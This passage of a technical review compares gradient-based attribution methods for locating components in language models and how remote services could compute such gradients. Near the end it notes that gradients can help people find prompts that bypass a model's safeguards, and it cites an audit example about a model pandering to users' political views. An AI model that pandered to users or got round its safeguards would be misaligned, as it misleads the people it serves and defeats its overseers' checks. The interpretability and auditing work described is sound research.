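GPT-2's MLP layers use a non-linear function called GELU, which multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. RelP treats Φ(x) as a constant in the backward pass. The slope is then Φ(x), which is the slope of a straight line from zero to the current point on the curve. The following cases, worked out from the formula, compare this with the ordinary derivative:

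| Patch to x | True change in output | Ordinary derivative | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1.00 | −0.17 | 0.32 |
| 1 to −1 | −1.00 | −2.17 | −1.68 |
| −1 to −0.9 | −0.007 | −0.008 | 0.016 |

RelP does better on the two large patches. On the small one, the ordinary derivative is nearly right and RelP gets the sign wrong.

RelP also freezes the normalization divisor. Some newer models have gated MLP layers, which multiply two values together, and RelP halves the gradient at that product. Linear layers keep their ordinary derivatives. Another available rule holds the attention weights constant, but Jafari and colleagues did not use it in their experiments.

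They compared RelP with attribution patching on 100 indirect object pairs in eight models, using the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers and the residual stream. The table gives the correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP:

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
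| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models, the exception being attention outputs in GPT-2 small. However, its correlations were lowest in Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested and the closest to those an outsider would want to study remotely. Correlation measures only whether the scores follow the same pattern as the true effects, so the scores could still all be too large or too small.

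On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP produced feature circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, using one backward pass instead of ten. The researcher has to choose suitable rules for each architecture, which takes some knowledge of the model's internals.

RelP doesn't change the output of the forward pass, so it adds almost no computation. As with a frozen divisor, the server has to apply the rules during the backward pass. For GELU, it could multiply the gradient with respect to the function's output by Φ(x), the ratio of that output to the input.

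### GIM and the effect of several changes at once

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues instead aim to estimate what happens when several interacting parts change together. They call their method Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM).

Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens with the same value vector. If a researcher lowers the attention score of one token, the softmax moves its weight to the other, and the head's output stays the same. Lowering both scores sends the attention elsewhere and changes the output. The gradient at each score is close to zero, as this formula shows:

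gradient at score j = w_j × sum over tokens k of w_k × (g_j − g_k)

Here w_j is the attention weight on token j and g_j is the gradient at that weight. For the two tokens with the same value, g_j − g_k is zero. Every other token has a tiny weight, so its term is tiny. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They found an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset.

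GIM recalculates the softmax for the backward pass at a temperature of 2, which means halving the scores first. If three tokens have scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, and the metric is the head's output, the weight on the third token rises from 0.009 to 0.063. The gradient at the first score rises from 0.0045 to 0.030, or to 0.015 if the program also divides by the temperature.

GIM also freezes the normalization divisor and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations: query times key, attention weight times value, and the product in a gated MLP. The paper illustrates the halving with an input of 3 that the model multiplies by 4 to get a query and by 5 to get a key. Their product is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting the input to zero changes the product by 180. The ordinary gradient of 120 gives an estimate of 3 × 120 = 360, and halving the gradient gives the correct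 180.

The correction suits a change all the way to zero, but not a small one. If the input falls only from 3 to 2.9, the product falls by 11.8, while the ordinary estimate is 12 and GIM's is 6. Halving is also wrong for a component that affects only the query, and Edin and colleagues acknowledge that it is too coarse when a component contributes more to one side of the product than to the other.

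On the circuit benchmark MIB, GIM averaged 2.13 across tasks and models for the share of the metric that its circuits recover, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for plain edge attribution patching. This score can exceed 1 because a circuit may do better than the full model. GIM and EAP-IG were about equal on the benchmark's other score, which measures the distance from the full model's behaviour. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at separating edges that raise the metric from edges that lower it. The distance score used absolute values, which discard that information.

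Zhang and Wang found nearly the opposite when they scored single attention heads, with GIM doing significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 model-task combinations. They measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. On the indirect object task in Llama-3.1-8B, this error was 30.6% for GIM and 19.8% for attribution patching.

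These results are compatible because the tests use different interventions. MIB changes every edge outside the circuit at once, so two tokens that can replace each other may both lose their influence. The single-head test changes one head, and the rest of the model can compensate. When either of two tokens is enough, activation patching of one score should give roughly zero. GIM misestimates that effect because it was designed to remove the compensation. The ordinary gradient, or a correction to it, is therefore better suited to research that will confirm single components by activation patching. GIM makes more sense for choosing a whole circuit.

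The evidence on GIM for single heads is also mixed. In another comparison by Zhang and Wang, which used 20 prompts on Pythia-410M and a different error measure, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%.

### Circuit tracing: freezing everything non-linear

Anthropic's circuit tracing removes enough non-linear steps from the backward pass to make the remaining calculation exactly linear. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that reads the residual stream at each layer and approximates the MLP outputs using sparse features. Each feature can contribute to the MLP output at its own layer and at every later one.

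To trace a feature on a particular prompt, the program runs a backward pass through the original model with the gradient blocked at MLP outputs, attention weights and normalization divisors. This leaves the forward values unchanged. The gradient can still flow along the residual stream and through the values that attention heads copy between tokens. Both routes are linear once the attention weights and divisors are fixed.

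The pass starts at the target feature's input, with the feature's encoder vector as the starting gradient. An edge from an earlier feature then has the weight

edge = (earlier feature's activity) × sum over layers it writes to of (its decoder vector for that layer) · (gradient arriving there)

The edges into a feature, including those from token vectors and error terms, add up to its input. The error terms represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Computing the edges requires no corrupted prompt, because they divide up a value from a single prompt instead of estimating the effect of a swap.

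The sums are exact for the frozen calculation, but that calculation can still differ from what the model does when something changes. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by perturbing features and found that the model's responses generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations. The graphs also don't show why a head attends to a token. When an 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" seemed to have little influence. The researchers suspect that it mainly affected where later heads attended, which the method can't show.

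Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that each target feature needs its own backward pass. Their open-source library runs the method on models with up to 14 billion parameters and lets users limit how many features it traces. At the roughly 100 active features per token in Ameisen and colleagues' work, tracing every feature on a 20-token prompt would take about 2,000 passes.

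A remote client could keep the transcoder locally. It would calculate the features from the residual stream, send their encoder vectors to the server and multiply the returned gradients by the decoder vectors. If every pass returned a gradient for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 entries, the 2,000 responses would total about 4.8 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Ameisen and colleagues also trained transcoders with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, but they work for the company that owns it.

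The three methods change many of the same operations:

| Operation | RelP | GIM | Circuit tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization divisor | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Query times key | Ordinary | Halved | Blocked |
| Softmax | Ordinary | Temperature of 2 | Blocked |
| Attention weight times value | Ordinary | Halved | Through the value only |
| MLP non-linear function | Partly constant | Ordinary | Blocked |
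| Product in a gated MLP | Halved | Halved | Blocked |

An owner could therefore support all three by offering a short list of options for each operation, without running the client's code. A method published later might need a rule that isn't on the list.

### The error as curvature

Zhang and Wang, whose paper appeared in June 2026, keep the ordinary derivative and estimate what it leaves out. Let δ be the change in one component's activation and H the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that activation. Extending the Taylor expansion by one term gives

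true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the attribution patching score, so the error is half the curvature along the patch plus the remainder. If the curvature changes at a rate of at most L along the patch, the remainder is at most L × |δ|³ / 6.

In the earlier example with the metric a + 2a², patching a from 1 to 3 has a true effect of 18, but attribution patching gives 10. The second derivative is 4, so the correction is ½ × 4 × 2² = 8, and the corrected score is exactly 18.

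The size of the correction relative to the original score also gives a warning sign:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |attribution patching score|)

Here the ratio of the correction to the score is 8 / 10 = 0.8. The correction hardly matters when this ratio is near zero, but when it is around 1, the correction is as large as the score and could reverse its sign.

For a long patch, the remainder can be larger than the correction. Zhang and Wang's answer is to divide the patch into K equal steps and apply the first and second derivatives at the start of each one, which reduces the limit on the remainder by a factor of K². The head with saturated attention from the discussion of AtP\* shows why this can be necessary. Reducing the gap between its two attention scores from 8 to 0 lowers the weight on the first token from 0.9997 to 0.5:

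| Method | Estimated fall in the weight |
|---|---|
| First derivative | 0.0027 |
| First and second derivatives | 0.013 |
| First and second derivatives, five steps | 0.476 |
| True fall | 0.500 |

A flat part of the curve has little slope and little curvature, so one correction barely helps. The reliability score is still 4, which correctly marks the estimate as untrustworthy.

### One product for each component

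H can be enormous, but the correction requires only its product with δ. The program runs a backward pass to get the gradient and records the operations of that pass. It then takes the dot product of the gradient and δ, and runs a second backward pass from the result. This gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ, which describes how the gradient would change if the activation moved slightly along δ. The correction is half the dot product of Hδ and δ.

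Ordinary attribution patching scores every component with one backward pass, but correcting those scores takes more than one joint Hessian-vector product. A product in which every component moves at once also includes the interactions between them. Suppose the metric is x² − 3xy, and a patch would move x and y from 0 to 1. Patching x alone raises the metric by 1. The gradient for x at the start is 0 and its own second derivative is 2, so the right correction is half of 2, or 1. A joint product gives x the entry 2 − 3 = −1, where the −3 comes from moving y too, so the correction is −0.5.

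Each component therefore needs its own product. Zhang and Wang are inconsistent about this. Their guarantee for correcting selected components uses each one's own curvature, but an appendix describes reading all the corrections off a single joint product. They report 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components on Pythia-410M, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching, which also fits a joint product. This makes it hard to tell how long separate corrections would take, or exactly which calculation produced the accuracy figures.

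If the program gives each component a random sign, moving it forwards or backwards, the interaction terms cancel on average over many products. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang and colleagues measured how noisy this is on the indirect object task in Qwen3-8B. With all 1,152 heads, the interactions were typically 77 times as large as a head's own curvature. Reducing the noise to the size of that curvature would take about 77², or 5,900, random products, so computing one product for each head would take less computation.

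### How much the second derivative helps

Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as in their comparison with GIM:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
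| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual completion | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error because the patches were too large. Five steps brought the error below its original level.

On factual completion, where the researchers replaced one token with a random one, even five steps with the second derivative left most of the error. Integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, did no better. In Gemma 2 2B, ten steps of integrated gradients left an error of 40.6%, compared with 40.7% for five steps with the second derivative. Both methods should approach the true effect as the steps get smaller, so their close agreement suggests that something other than the slope limited the accuracy.

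The ordinary gradient already had little error for neurons read after their non-linear function. In Pythia-410M, the correction reduced the median error for these neurons only from 4.3% to 4.0%, while for neurons read before the function it reduced the error from 35.2% to 11.7%.

A correction can also raise the rank of an important head that attribution patching underestimates. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated tokens had the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect object task. Attribution patching ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

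Correcting only the heads with a reliability score of at least 0.1 captured 97% of the improvement in GPT-2 small with 28% of the computation. The actual saving is smaller, because calculating a component's score already includes calculating its correction. The score could save computation if it were used to decide which components get five steps, or if a joint product could provide a rough version of it with little computation.

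To offer these corrections, a server must record the operations of a backward pass as well as the forward pass, which takes more memory than a retained graph. Its attention software must also support second derivatives, which many of the fastest programs don't. The multi-step version must also write intermediate activations into the model. But the client sends only the list of components and the two prompts, and the server can return one number per component.

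### Guided-AP: using exact measurements to correct the rest

Nanda had recommended patching the highest-scoring components to check their scores. Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, also uses the patching results to improve the scores of unpatched components. It relies on the fact that most of the errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign.

In the main test, the researchers allowed 256 exact measurements for each MLP layer. They divided the layer's neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their attribution patching scores, then patched eight neurons from each group. They used the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the highest scores. They then corrected the estimate for every unpatched neuron by the median error of the 64 neurons sampled from the groups. For example, if most of those 64 neurons had true effects about 0.02 above their estimates,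 the estimate for every unpatched neuron would go up by about 0.02.

Gemma 2 9B has 14,336 neurons per layer, so the 256 measurements covered less than 2% of them. Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17% on the indirect object task, 20% on subject–verb agreement and 26% on factual completion, compared with spending the same computing time only on checking the highest scores. The reductions were 11–24% in Qwen3-14B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B.

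The median error has to come from a sample that represents ordinary neurons. When the researchers took it from the highest-scoring neurons instead, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

A comparison on 30 indirect object prompts in Gemma 2 9B shows the cost of the alternatives. The error is the total absolute error divided by the total size of the true effects:

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
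|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.29 |
| Exact checks of the highest scores | 1.29% | 2.61 |
| Second derivative for 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.69 |
| Second derivative for 256 neurons, five steps | 1.31% | 169.23 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.69 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

Computing the second derivative with five steps took longer for 256 neurons than activation patching took for all 14,336. In a separate measurement on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact checks. The checks ran in batches of 16 while the products ran one at a time, so better software might narrow the gap. But plain forward passes are easy to batch, which favours exact checks on a server designed for ordinary text generation.

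The table also shows that attribution patching was already within 1.5% overall, and that checking the highest scores found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Guided-AP is therefore more useful for getting accurate values for many neurons than for listing the top ten.

### Errors that recur across prompts

Guided-AP can also use errors measured on one set of prompts to correct scores on another. If attribution patching overestimates a component on some prompts of a task, it often does so on others. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts and averaged the errors for each attention head. They added these averages to the heads' mean scores on 100 new prompts, without doing any patching on those prompts.

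On factual completion, this reduced the error of the mean scores by 75–79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using the 1,600 measured effects directly as the heads' average effects would have been 6 to 15 times less accurate across all the tasks. Errors seem to vary less between prompts than the effects do.

The same procedure made the mean scores 52% worse on the indirect object task in Qwen2.5-7B and did not clearly help on subject–verb agreement. The researchers had chosen which heads to measure on each prompt by the size of the heads' scores. A head's errors on prompts where it scores high may differ from its usual errors, so the learned correction can have the wrong sign or be too large. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size.

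Where the correction helped, its measurements were also worth the computing time only after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For shorter studies, exact checks of the highest scores on each prompt were a better use of that time.

Like Nanda's original procedure, Guided-AP only needs a server to run one ordinary backward pass and overwrite activations in forward passes. However, taking 256 measurements per layer across all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B would require 10,752 patched runs for each prompt pair. A server could accept a list of patches, run them in batches and return a single number for each. The client can do everything else, including choosing the sample and calculating the median.

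### Without a corrupted prompt

All of these estimates except circuit tracing need a second prompt. The spectral method in *Beyond Patching* (November 2026) uses paraphrases instead. That paper is by Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the developers of Guided-AP.

The method starts with examples of the task and several paraphrases of each. It calculates the gradient of a loss with respect to the model's weights and averages it over each example's paraphrases, which should cancel the effects of wording. For the attention part and the MLP part of each layer, it then uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the averaged gradients, and keeps enough directions to account for 95% of their squared length.

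A head's score is the product of two numbers. The first measures how well the examples' gradients agree in direction across that part of the layer. The second is the head's share of the main directions, adjusted for its number of weights. For attention heads, the calculation includes only the value and output matrices, so it ignores the query and key matrices that determine where a head attends.

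On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the ten highest-scoring heads all belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. The method can propose a circuit without a corrupted prompt, but the researchers still used corrupted activations to test their circuits. Checking a proposed circuit by activation patching requires choosing a corrupted prompt.

For the heads and MLP layers that the method scores in GPT-2 small, each example's gradient has about 71 million numbers, or 7.1 billion for 100 examples. A server wouldn't have to send them, because the scores depend only on the dot products between the examples' gradients, taken separately for each head and each MLP matrix. With 144 heads, 24 MLP matrices and 100 examples, that is about 1.7 million numbers, and the client could calculate every score from them.

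## Systems that compute gradients for remote users

The main system that computes activation gradients for outside researchers is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service for open-weight models. The US National Science Foundation funds it, and users send it experiments through NNsight, a Python library. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes both the library and the service.

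Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool from 2021, let researchers attach arbitrary code to a model on a remote cluster. That code could interfere with other people's work, so each user needed a separate copy of the model. Petals (2023) spreads a model's layers over many volunteers' computers. The client can receive the residual stream between layers, change it and send it on. Petals servers can also run backward through their layers and return the gradients at those boundaries, a feature meant for training small add-ons to the model. These gradients are enough for attribution patching on the residual stream, where the estimates are poor, but not on attention heads or neurons.

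### Sending the experiment to the model

NDIF runs the user's code on the server that hosts the model, so most activations never leave that server. The user writes ordinary PyTorch operations inside a block of Python code. In the 2024 design, NNsight records these operations as an intervention graph instead of running them immediately. The graph is a list of steps with links to the points in the model where each step reads or writes a value. An edit to layer 5 can't depend on a value from layer 10 in the same run, because the model computes layer 10 later.

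NNsight converts the graph to JSON and sends it to the server. The server carries out each step when the model reaches the relevant point. It deletes intermediate values once no later step uses them, and returns only those the user marked with `.save()`. The client needs a description of the model's architecture to write the request, but it doesn't need the weights.

Gradients work in much the same way. When a user requests `.grad` on an activation, the server captures the gradient once the backward pass reaches that activation. The user can then save or change it like any other value. One example in the paper sets one layer's gradient to zero and doubles another's. According to NDIF's current documentation, *NNsight Best Practices*, users must open a block on the backward call and read the gradients inside it. Setting `retain_graph=True` keeps the graph for another backward pass.

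### An attribution patching request

For the prompts about Mary and John, a request for one MLP layer's output and gradient on the corrupted prompt could look like this in the current syntax:

```python
with model.trace(corrupted, remote=True):
    a = model.model.layers[10].mlp.output.save()
    logits = model.output.logits[0, -1]
    with (logits[mary] - logits[john]).backward():
        g = a.grad.save()
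```

`mary` and `john` are the two names' positions in the vocabulary. A second request, with no backward pass, gets the same layer's output on the clean prompt. The client can then calculate the layer's score from the two outputs and `g`. To score more components, the user saves their activations too and reads all the gradients from the same backward pass. NNsight can also combine both runs in one session, so the server does the arithmetic and returns only the scores.

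If the server has frozen the weights, the user must also mark an early activation as requiring gradients, or the backward pass will fail.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example of remote attribution patching that loops over a list of components. For neurons, it reads a module's input instead of its output, because the input to an MLP layer's second matrix contains the neurons' activations after the non-linear function. Similarly, the input to the attention output matrix contains the separate outputs of the heads.

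AtP\* is a harder test because it needs more than one set of gradients. The following table matches its needs to features in the paper, the documentation and the project's page, PyPI's *nnsight*, which covers version 0.8.4 from November 2026:

| What AtP\* needs | Where a user can get it |
|---|---|
| Queries and keys as they enter the dot product | Inside the attention module, using `.source` |
| Gradients at head outputs | Input to the attention output matrix |
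| Several backward passes from one forward pass | `retain_graph=True` |
| A gradient set to zero partway through | Assignment to `.grad` |
| Real patches to check the top scores | Assignment to a module's input or output |

GradDrop requires the user to zero the gradients at the outputs of the attention and MLP modules inside a layer. In most implementations, the layer's own output is the whole residual stream, so zeroing the gradient there would stop it from reaching any earlier component.

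The public repository `atp_star` implements Kramár and colleagues' method, using NNsight for caching and interventions. Its task list includes the query and key corrections, GradDrop, and separating the code from GPT-2. The repository is not evidence that the full method runs on a large hosted model.

### Measured overhead

The NDIF paper compares remote activation patching with running the same experiment on a dedicated machine with four H100 GPUs. Each test used a batch of 32 indirect object prompts, and the times are in seconds:

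| Model | Loading, own machine | Setup, NDIF | Patching, own machine | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| OPT-66B | 23.7 | 0.4 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.6 | 0.7 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

Running remotely added 0.3 to 0.9 seconds across eight OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. This delay hardly matters for attribution patching, which needs only one or two requests per prompt pair. Exact checks that patch each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads in a separate request would take about ten minutes longer at half a second each, so they are better run in batches or a single session.

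Waiting for other users' requests to finish can take longer. In a test with up to 100 simultaneous users of Llama-3.1-8B, the median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, because the server ran their requests one at a time. The paper gives no timings for backward passes.

### Whether gradients work on the largest models

NDIF lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models on its site, offers free access keys and describes all its models as open for public use. Its page *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B and gpt-oss-20B among the models that users can have loaded on demand. However, according to lmprobe's *Remote Execution*, the documentation for a separate tool that uses NDIF, only users in the United States have access. Researchers elsewhere may need to confirm access before planning a study around NDIF.

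The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so NDIF splits their weight matrices across several. When the user's code reads a value that is split across these GPUs, the server joins the pieces, runs the code on the full value and splits it again. For gradients to be correct, the backward pass must also go through these steps and send each GPU its part of the gradient.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report no test of this. One of their examples trains an adapter on the last MLP layer of Llama 3.1 70B, so the gradient passes through only the final normalization and output matrix. Another trains a small network on activations from the 405B model. The gradient for that network doesn't have to pass through the model, and the code is only a sketch, since it assumes activations with 4,096 entries when the model's residual stream has 16,384. A design diagram from NDIF shows a user requesting gradients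 from a one-trillion-parameter model, but it is not an experiment.

Sources disagree about whether NNsight supports remote gradients. Smithery's *nnsight remote interpretability*, a third-party guide, says that gradients don't work in remote execution, but the paper's attribution patching example uses `remote=True`, and the current project page says that the same code runs locally and remotely. The guide's example calls the backward pass without the block that the documentation now requires, so the guide may describe another version. Remote gradients are clearly part of NNsight's design, but the published examples don't show that they work through every layer of the largest hosted models.

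A user can check a returned gradient with two more forward passes. They raise one activation in an early layer slightly in one pass, lower it by the same amount in the other, and divide the difference in the metric by the difference in the activation. The result should be close to the returned gradient. An early layer is the best place to test because its gradient passes through all the later layers. In 16-bit arithmetic, the change must be large enough to stand out from rounding errors.

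### Why serving software can't simply run backward

Companies usually serve models with an inference engine such as vLLM, open-source software for generating text quickly for many users. The engine keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens and discards most other activations. Many of its fastest operations have no backward version, and it often replays a fixed sequence of GPU commands without building the record that PyTorch needs to compute gradients.

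The obvious workaround is to run a second copy of the model in training software, which the owner must already have because it trained the model. Open-source reinforcement learning uses a similar arrangement. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a vLLM server that generates the text and a separate trainer that computes the loss and runs the backward pass.

The second copy takes up GPUs and runs more slowly. According to *vLLM-Lens*, a 2026 post introducing the UK government's plug-in of that name, the Hugging Face Transformers library is about ten times slower than vLLM. That comparison involves generating text one token at a time. Attribution patching can process a whole prompt at once, so the difference should be smaller.

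The engine's saved keys and values can also cause errors in the gradients. If two requests begin with the same text, an engine may reuse the keys and values from the first one. These are saved without a record of how the model computed them, so backpropagation stops at them and the gradient leaves out any effect that earlier tokens have through them. For a gradient request, the engine has to process the entire prompt again.

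The record takes up memory, but training software can move part of it to the host computer's ordinary memory. NVIDIA reports that this allowed a training run of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, to process batches of 8 on each device instead of 2. For Llama 3.1 405B, moving the queries, keys and values to host memory made training 2.9% faster, because the transfers overlapped with computation. Training also uses memory for other purposes, but these runs show that backward passes through models of this size are routine.

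#### Attention that never stores its weights

Fused attention calculates the attention weights in small blocks and discards each block after using it. The training version recalculates the blocks during the backward pass to compute gradients. The forward pass needs two large matrix products, one for the scores and one for the weighted average of the values. The backward pass needs five, one to recalculate the scores and four for the gradients.

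According to a talk for users of the communication library MVAPICH, eight large arrays are in memory during this step: the queries, keys, values and output, and their gradients. The attention weights are not among them. To get gradients at the weights, a user can calculate them from the values and the output gradients, as AtP\* allows, or ask the server to use slower attention software that stores the full matrix of weights.

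#### Quantized weights

Many servers store weights in 8 bits or fewer to save memory. PyTorch supports automatic gradients only for 16-, 32- and 64-bit floating-point numbers and for complex numbers. But attribution patching doesn't need gradients for the weights, so the server can convert each matrix to 16 bits, use it and discard the converted copy.

When Snowflake, a cloud data company, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B with an adapter, it stored the model's frozen weights in 8 bits. This reduced the memory the weights needed from 825 to 417 gigabytes, but required extra work to convert them.

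Quantized activations are harder to differentiate through because rounding turns a smooth function into a series of steps, each with zero slope. The usual fix is to ignore the rounding in the backward pass. This gives the gradient of a smooth version of the model, so the effects it predicts may differ slightly from those of exact patches on the quantized model.

#### Models split across machines

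When several GPUs each hold part of a weight matrix, each computes part of the output. In the backward pass, each also computes part of the gradient at the input, and the software has to add these parts. If two GPUs compute 3 and −2.9 for one entry, the correct gradient is 0.1, but a hook placed before the addition would return 3 or −2.9, depending on the GPU.

When a group of GPUs splits each layer, the GPUs add their parts of the output together, and each ends up with the same copy of the residual stream. vLLM-Lens therefore reads it from only one GPU. Heads and neurons are spread across the group, so the server has to collect them. Training software already performs the additions, and the extra delay for the user is mostly the time spent moving the requested values between machines.

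#### Experts and their router

A mixture-of-experts model has many MLPs, called experts, in each layer. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. The gradient can flow through the chosen experts and the weights that the router gives them, but not through the choice of experts, which is discrete.

Suppose a router scores expert A at 1.2 and expert B at 1.0 and runs only the expert with the higher score. A adds 2 to the metric, and B would subtract 1. If a patch raises B's score to 1.5, the router switches to B and the metric falls by 3. The metric's gradient with respect to B's score is zero, so attribution patching predicts no change. Averaging the gradient over several steps between 1.0 and 1.5 doesn't help, because the slope is zero on both sides of the jump.

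If the two prompts use different experts, a neuron in an expert that ran only on the clean prompt has no activation or gradient on the corrupted prompt. The client could treat the missing activation as zero, but it could get a gradient only from the clean run.

A server can reduce these problems by returning the router's scores and choices for both prompts. The client can then see which tokens changed experts and use activation patching for those cases. The server could also force both runs to use the same experts, with little extra computation. This makes the gradient more reliable but leaves out any effect a component has by changing the route. The server could include that effect without rerunning the whole model by recalculating the router's choice for a patch, running the newly chosen experts and multiplying the change in the layer's output by its gradient. This resembles the AtP\* attention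 correction, but it requires running extra experts for every patch that changes the route.

### Plug-ins for inference engines

Several projects have made the internals of served models easier to read and edit. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in that captures hidden states, captures queries and keys, or adds steering vectors. The plug-in recalculates the attention weights of selected heads from their queries and keys, much as a client using AtP\* would, but none of its three functions runs a backward pass.

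*vLLM-Lens* reads and steers the residual stream on much larger models. On Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, it ran three lie-detection probes over 371 examples in under four and a half minutes on four machines. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, capturing one layer's activations slowed vLLM by only about 20%. The developers call its focus on the residual stream an important limitation and suggest NNsight or TransformerLens for other uses.

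Two other systems work within the forward pass. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) captures attention, MLP and layer outputs on models split across GPUs. *OrigaMI* (2026) supports applications that read one layer and use the result to edit a later one in the same run. There are also commercial reasons for such access. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) notes that some servers already use hidden states to speed up text generation.

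These tools could supply the clean activations and some of the exact patches for attribution patching, while a separate copy of the model supplies the gradients. The activations from both prompts should come from the same copy, because rounding differences between the two programs would otherwise become part of the activation difference.

### Hosted fine-tuning

Fine-tuning services run backward passes for outside users as their main business. Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, trains adapters for open-weight models, including large mixture-of-experts models. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay frozen. One API call runs a forward and a backward pass on the user's examples, and another updates the adapter.

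Users can also supply their own loss. The server sends the log-probabilities of the target tokens to the client, which calculates the loss and its gradient with respect to those log-probabilities. The client then returns this gradient for the server's backward pass. A service can therefore accept a metric without running the user's code, though this requires an extra forward pass. But the server keeps the gradients it computes, and the user gets adapter weights rather than activation gradients.

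NNsight can also train an adapter on the user's own loss, and its users can request activation gradients during the same backward pass.

An adapter's weights are a poor substitute for these gradients. A common type, called LoRA, multiplies an activation x by two small matrices, A and B, and adds the result to the layer's output. If g is the gradient at that output, then

gradient for B = sum over tokens of (xA)ᵀ g

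With 4 columns in A and a 14-token prompt, the gradient for B contains four different mixtures of the 14 tokens' gradients, too few to separate them. The first update from the Adam optimizer reveals even less, because it changes every weight by about the same amount and so shows the sign of each gradient entry but not its size.

A service that trains models for remote users could support attribution patching with a small change. It would need to let users add a trainable vector of zeros to one activation at one token, and return the vector's gradient before the optimizer used it. The vector wouldn't change the model's output, and its gradient would equal the activation gradient. The backward pass would be the same one the service already runs for training.

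## What owners of closed models risk and what outsiders can get

A fine-tuning service could return activation gradients after a small change to its software, but the owner of a closed model might not want to share them with outsiders. Activations and gradients can reveal the model's weights, and gradients can help people find prompts that bypass its safeguards.

### The case for access

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 studied models built by the papers' own authors or their employers, 9 studied open models and 2 used a mixture. None worked only through an API. One interviewee said that interpretability currently needs "everything", including full access to the code. In August 2023, no API from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google offered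 activations or gradients.

Bucknall and Trager left model internals out of their proposed research API because internals are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. They define gradient access as access to derivatives with respect to the weights, but one of the works they cite as using such access, Nanda's post on attribution patching, needs derivatives with respect to activations. An interface that followed their definition would return the wrong gradients for attribution patching.

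Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that tests of inputs and outputs can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every input. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. If a classifier can't predict from the model's activations whether a user is liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence against pandering than a set of even-handed answers. Attribution patching would need what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights.

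*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit and stresses that it carries fewer risks and that its results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Attribution scores are not guaranteed to be faithful in this way, which is one reason outsiders would also need to run real patches.

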